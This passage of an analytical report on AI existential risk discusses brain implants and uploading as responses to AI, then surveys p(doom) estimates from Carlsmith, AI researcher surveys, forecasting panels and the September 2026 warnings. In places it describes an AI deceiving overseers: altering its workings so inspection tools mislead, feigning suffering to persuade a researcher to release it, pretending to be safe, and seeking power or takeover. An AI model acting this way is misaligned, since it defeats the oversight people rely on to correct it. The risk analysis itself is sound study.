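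In a dangerous situation, people may want a bottleneck, because the hour of human decisions in the example is also an hour in which somebody can say no. A law that required human approval for certain decisions would delay every competitor equally, so nobody would lose business by obeying it. The law would have to apply across borders, though, and the people giving approval would have to understand what they were approving.

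Because the biological part is so slow, Sotala and Yampolskiy think the most promising form of enhancement is uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. An uploaded mind could run faster on faster hardware, and engineers could change any part of it without surgery. They point out that it hardly matters here whether an upload would still be the same person, since uploads could help protect humanity even if they were not.

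A bigger problem is that enhancement may come too late. Yudkowsky compares uploading to upgrading a live bird until it can carry passengers, which would be harder than working out how flight works and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an opposing analogy, in which someone who knows no architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Progress since their survey favours Yudkowsky's view. AI systems now do a substantial share of AI research, while the best brain implants read intended movements from a small area of cortex.

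Even if uploads came first, AI might overtake them. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a mind that evolved to run a body would be weaker in a purely digital world than an AI built for that world, unless the mind changed into something very unlike a human. Uploads would also face a new danger, because anyone who took over the hardware could replace an uploaded person with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. A flaw in widely used software could expose many people to this at once.

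### Surveillance and coercion

Implants could also give some people more control over others. niplav cites a 2020 essay that treats brain-computer interfaces as a risk factor for a stable worldwide totalitarian regime. Present devices are far from making such control possible. They decode attempted movements and speech from volunteers who help calibrate them, and nothing suggests that they could reveal what somebody thinks of the government.

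The direction of development is less reassuring. Users of Neuralink's speech implant used to press a button to start and stop the decoding. In the new prototype, software monitors brain activity to detect when the user wants to speak. This helps people who are losing the use of their hands, but it requires the device to monitor their brain activity all the time.

An implant that showed which police officers were about to refuse an order would remove much of the protection that people have even under a dictator, and one that could write to the brain might remove the rest. Imperfect mind-reading would be enough for the regime. If the device detected only strong anger at the sight of the leader's portrait, and people knew it, most would try hard not to feel any.

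People could be coerced even without a dictator. If implanted staff worked twice as fast, other applicants would have to choose between an operation and a worse job. The company running an implant's software could also raise its price or withdraw it, and a patient who speaks through an implant can't easily change supplier. Vinge's sinister elite might be the service's owners rather than its users.

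The danger increases with the number of users, and so does the protection that enhancement is supposed to offer. A few thousand enhanced people would do little to keep eight billion safe, so a government that believed in the plan would have a reason to make implants compulsory.

### What enhancement could still contribute

The most practical case for implants is that they might help people supervise AI. niplav suggests that someone connected to a system might follow its reasoning as it happens and notice if it tried to hide a plan. But a person at a keyboard can inspect the same reasoning, only more slowly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to an AI, and they would have had to even if implants had doubled their reading speed.

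Closer inspection is also risky, because an AI that understood both human psychology and the tools people use to examine it could change its own workings to make the tools display something misleading. For instance, it could try to persuade a sympathetic researcher to let it out by appearing to suffer from its confinement. It could do this without sending any signals into the researcher's brain.

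Another proposal is to use implants to learn what people value. Developers now rely heavily on ratings, and a thumbs-up contains very little information. In niplav's simplest version, an AI shows a person with an implant several possible outcomes, reads from the implant how desirable the person finds each one, and looks for ways to bring about the best. More detailed data might well help, for example by showing hesitation that a rating leaves out.

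But niplav doubts that the brain separates what people ultimately want from what they want as a means to something else. Also, users of the flattering chatbots approved of the flattery, and a brain sensor would probably have recorded that approval more accurately without showing that the flattery was bad for them.

Enhanced researchers might also solve the alignment problem sooner. But the researchers who make AI more powerful would want the same implants, so both kinds of work would speed up together. Enhancement would help only if safety researchers got it first or benefited more from it. niplav began as a sceptic and ended up valuing research on interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but still prefers interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

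Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the most ambitious version, a team of uploaded researchers running much faster than everyone else. At a hundred times normal speed, the team would have a century to work on the problem for every year that passed outside. They might not need to sacrifice safety for speed, but they would have enormous power over everyone else, so they would have to be extremely trustworthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy think uploading could give people time to develop other solutions but wouldn't be a lasting solution by itself. They still count merging with machines among the most promising medium-term proposals, alongside regulation and keeping AI confined.

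Enhancement and slower AI development would support each other. If machine ability doubled every three years instead of every 3.6 months, machines would take ten years instead of one to match a tenfold gain in human ability. That might be long enough to test implants properly, offer them to more than a small elite and write laws against their abuse. It would also give people time to find out whether they can be enhanced that much. But Musk and Altman, the best-known backers of enhancement, also run companies that are racing to build more capable AI, which shortens the time in which their own implants could make a difference.

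## How likely the scenario is judged to be

People who put a number on the danger from AI are rarely estimating the chance of a war. The figures known as p(doom), for "probability of doom", may cover human extinction, a takeover that leaves most people alive, or any disaster in which AI plays a part, including one that terrorists cause with its help. Machines could take over by fraud, without a war, or fight a war and lose. The probability of a war could therefore be higher or lower than that of a takeover, although the two scenarios share most of their premises.

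### Carlsmith's six steps

One way to estimate the scenario's probability is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this for an AI takeover by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The AI systems he considered would outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and would make plans and understand how more power would help them. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

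| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 (per cent) | Illustration (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 | 100 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 100 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek unintended power | 40 | 40 |
| Some systems in use seek such power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 65 |
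| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40 | 40 |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95 | 95 |
| All six | about 5 | about 10 |

The result covers takeover, whether or not people survive it. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Carlsmith did not propose the last column, which only illustrates how the answer changes if the first two steps are treated as certain. That assumption is more plausible now that companies compete to sell agents that plan over many steps. It nearly doubles the product, from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent. But new evidence should also change the probabilities of the later steps, sometimes downwards. Carlsmith gave the fourth step a 35 per cent chance of not happening, partly because he expected smaller incidents to warn people first. The Hugging Face break-in was such a warning. It made unintended behaviour by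 capable agents look more likely, but it also gave companies a reason to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

The third and fifth steps lower the product most. If both had a probability of 80 per cent, Carlsmith's original 5 per cent would rise to about 21 per cent. He thought training against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, though a system could pretend to be safe. He also pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everyone. The product ranged from about 1 per cent with his most optimistic values to about 40 per cent with his most pessimistic. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

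Carlsmith briefly considered a settlement in which people share power with AIs they can't correct. He thought the situation would already be dire by then, and doubted the arrangement would last, because the AIs would still have reasons to seek more power.

### Errors that long chains invite

Yudkowsky calls the typical mistake in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the result. Someone who never gives any step more than 80 per cent can't get more than about 26 per cent from six steps, or about 11 per cent from ten, whatever the steps are about.

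Estimating the chance of a scenario with several steps means judging each step as if the earlier ones had happened, which is hard to do properly. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is very hard to align. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is 36.5 per cent, because if the first step happens, that is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other two much more likely.

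Carlsmith knew about both errors. He rewrote his argument with three steps instead of six and got about 5 per cent again, but he didn't think this was much of a check because he was already used to the six-step version.

Carlsmith's chain also leaves out other routes to the same end. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also doesn't count disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment is missing for the same reason.

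All of this suggests that 5 per cent is too low, but there are also reasons to think it is too high. When an argument has few steps, readers can miss how many things have to happen together. Carlsmith says his own story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that he mostly discusses the subject with his friends and colleagues, who are unusually worried about it.

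In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gets a lower figure by accounting for the uncertainty in each step. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. He argues that averages mislead when the inputs might be wrong by several factors of ten. For example, a disaster might need two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 1 per cent or 100 per cent. The average risk is then about 25 per cent, but there is a three in four chance that the true risk is 1 per cent or less. This is a helpful way to describe the uncertainty, but the average still matters, just as it is sensible to insure a house even though most houses never burn down.

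### What AI researchers answer

Researchers can avoid the chain by asking a large number of experts for the final figure. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023 they put one of three questions to each of several random groups. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers include takeovers that people survive:

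| Cause | Answers | Median (per cent) | Mean (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent would have the same median and mean as the first row. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the mean of 14.4 per cent and calls it extinction risk. That mean makes the typical researcher sound nearly three times as worried as the median suggests, and extinction is a narrower event than the one in the question.

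In the second row, the median for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is twice the median for one caused by AI advances in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. The more specific question probably made respondents think of a particular danger. The survey produced other inconsistencies of this kind. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to beat people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

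Only 15 per cent of the people contacted for the survey took part, which would skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its 2025 *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underestimate its methods.

The survey listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median researcher thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

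The same researchers were much too cautious about what AI would be able to do. They gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years, and the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The early proof is a reason to distrust the researchers' dates, but it is little evidence of whether capable machines would turn against people.

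*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Their policy preference doesn't show how high they thought the risk was, since a cautious person might want to stop at a risk of 1 per cent while an enthusiast might carry on at 10 per cent.

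Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that experts disagree partly because many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's two camps as people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. But this may be because people who find an argument alarming spend more time on it than people who find it silly.

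Survey results clearly depend on how people come to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that asked an audience nearly the same question before the event began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. Slight differences in the question and improvements in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

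### A tournament and an argument between sceptics and the worried

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 that brought together experts on various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the headline estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6 per cent for the experts and 1 per cent for the superforecasters. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and disease.

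*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

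The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked through their disagreement in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not have counted. The concerned group's median estimate was 20 per cent, about 170 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent.

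Matthews, who wrote about the project for Vox, concluded that the gap doesn't come from a lack of information or of exposure to the other side, because so much new information and argument should then have moved people further. The institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Sceptics and worried experts disagree partly about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. Both groups may agree that very capable machines would be dangerous but disagree about when they will arrive, or how long people will have to prepare. A few weeks of debate can hardly settle that, because neither side can point to a past event that proves the other wrong.

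Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, if to anyone, because trained forecasters usually predict better than specialists. This is reasonable for elections and wars, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and the tournament asked about the rest of the century.

### The newer panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that experts and superforecasters have grown closer in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to reach one software milestone in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their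 forecast of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had.

The panel's next survey covered any catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. This definition includes deaths from misuse but excludes a takeover without mass killing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates for two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the estimated risk is 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates rise to 5 and 10 per cent.

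The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, experts put the probability at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Someone who expects faster progress than the panel does should therefore start from a higher number. There are some grounds for expecting faster progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so about a year later.

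A study that MIT researchers published in June 2026 produced much higher figures because its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as an AI-caused event with over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. An AI accident could therefore qualify without any deaths, and the financial threshold is below the roughly $160 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that the highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but this category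 includes people misusing such systems as well as machines acting against human goals.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, estimates the probability of a narrower event, extinction or near-extinction. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the Metaculus estimate was 5 per cent by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

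The institute now also publishes forecasts by AI models, which it says are approaching superforecasters in accuracy. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first question in the AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent. Nine tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with a range of 0 to 70 per cent for the same share of human researchers. In 88 per cent of their answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause.

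This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. More expensive models gave higher figures, which might mean that greater capability leads to higher estimates of the danger, or only that those models draw on different polls. Governments that start to rely on such models may mistake old human guesses for new evidence.

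### The warnings of September 2026

People inside AI companies can see systems that the public hasn't seen, so their estimates might reflect information that panels lack. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, Veiga reports. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, responded by putting it above 10 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that Hubinger assured the public that Anthropic was trying its best.

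Even if AI progresses rapidly, the panel's experts estimate only a 5 per cent chance of an event by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent risk is about 1 per cent a year.

Dario Amodei's estimate, often compared with Hubinger's, covers a different event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute calls his 25 per cent a chance of extinction, though the quotation doesn't mention extinction. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would turn out "catastrophic", an even vaguer outcome.

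*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom", from below 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe, so the estimates may not all answer the same question. But different definitions can't explain a roughly 10,000-fold gap.

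The reports of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings include no calculation that others could check. The two also worked for the same company, so their similar figures are weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number to escape a complicated question. According to Prothom Alo, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable.

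Their warnings still deserve some weight as testimony. An engineer who says a bridge feels unsafe gives people a good reason to inspect it, even if the engineer can't justify a particular probability of collapse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". According to Insider.gr's summary, Bloomberg said that September that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the odds are worryingly high.

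### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. They allow for three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is to rely on a forecaster's own judgement, and they call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

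One objection to trusting forecasts of this scenario is that a forecaster's record on other questions can't justify that trust. In a thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability and another is just as good but never goes below 1 per cent. If each judged a different set of events, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better, because the second is wrong only about rare events, and only slightly. Almost any test could therefore fail to expose the error in an estimate of 1 per cent for something with a true risk of one in a million.

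The example exaggerates the difficulty, since most of its events aren't rare. If somebody gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 unrelated dangers and none occurred, they would look much too pessimistic, because at those odds the chance of at least one occurring is above 99 per cent. But it would still be unclear whether skill at judging floods and bank failures carries over to machines that nobody has built.

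Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A common scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens but barely penalizes one who overestimates a tiny risk. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the newer figures were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel. They think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, can be useful because they can soon be checked.

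Their deeper objection is that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them a reason they could accept, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason. Officials also interpret the numbers very differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would even increase the danger. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is respectable for ordinary products, but it is harder to defend when billions of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

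*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people to account. Nobody can be proved wrong for saying that AI "might" be dangerous, but a forecaster who gives probabilities for many nearer events builds up a record that others can check. This argument answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about extinction forecasts, because no one would survive an extinction to score them.

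A reader of the original essay argued that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, and can't work that out from a single p(doom). People can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything. There is no such baseline for AI, because it exists only if companies build it, and they already try to make it controllable because customers want that. Someone who gives an estimate of 10 per cent may already be assuming that people will respond well, or that they won't.

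Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these estimates is solid enough to settle a policy alone. But a government that rejects them all still has to decide whether to act. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. A government that trusted this figure would have reason to spend heavily on safety, so much of the dispute is over whether to trust any of these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, which is good advice whichever estimate is closest.

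### Hype and distraction

Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising. Prothom Alo reports that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public, and that a technology that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a large investment. Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who called the doomsday arguments science fiction, told Gulf News that the arguments also help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people.

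AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate the danger, but it explains only some of the behaviour. Coxon left his job and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to help sell their shares. Academics with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Amodei and more than 1,000 other technology workers asked the US government in July to support a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. A sceptic can answer that a slowdown binding everybody suits the companies already ahead, and that a two-week pause is a small sacrifice. A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount its estimate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is zero.

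Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as job losses and discrimination against minorities. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in their 2026 preface that a focus on superintelligence gets in the way of a broader idea of safety. This objection is strongest where the two concerns compete for money or parliamentary time, and weaker for measures that serve both. Independent testing and tighter limits on what agents can reach might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and they would also help against a more dangerous system later. Even Russell told AFP that he thinks people misusing AI are the greater danger over the next year or two.
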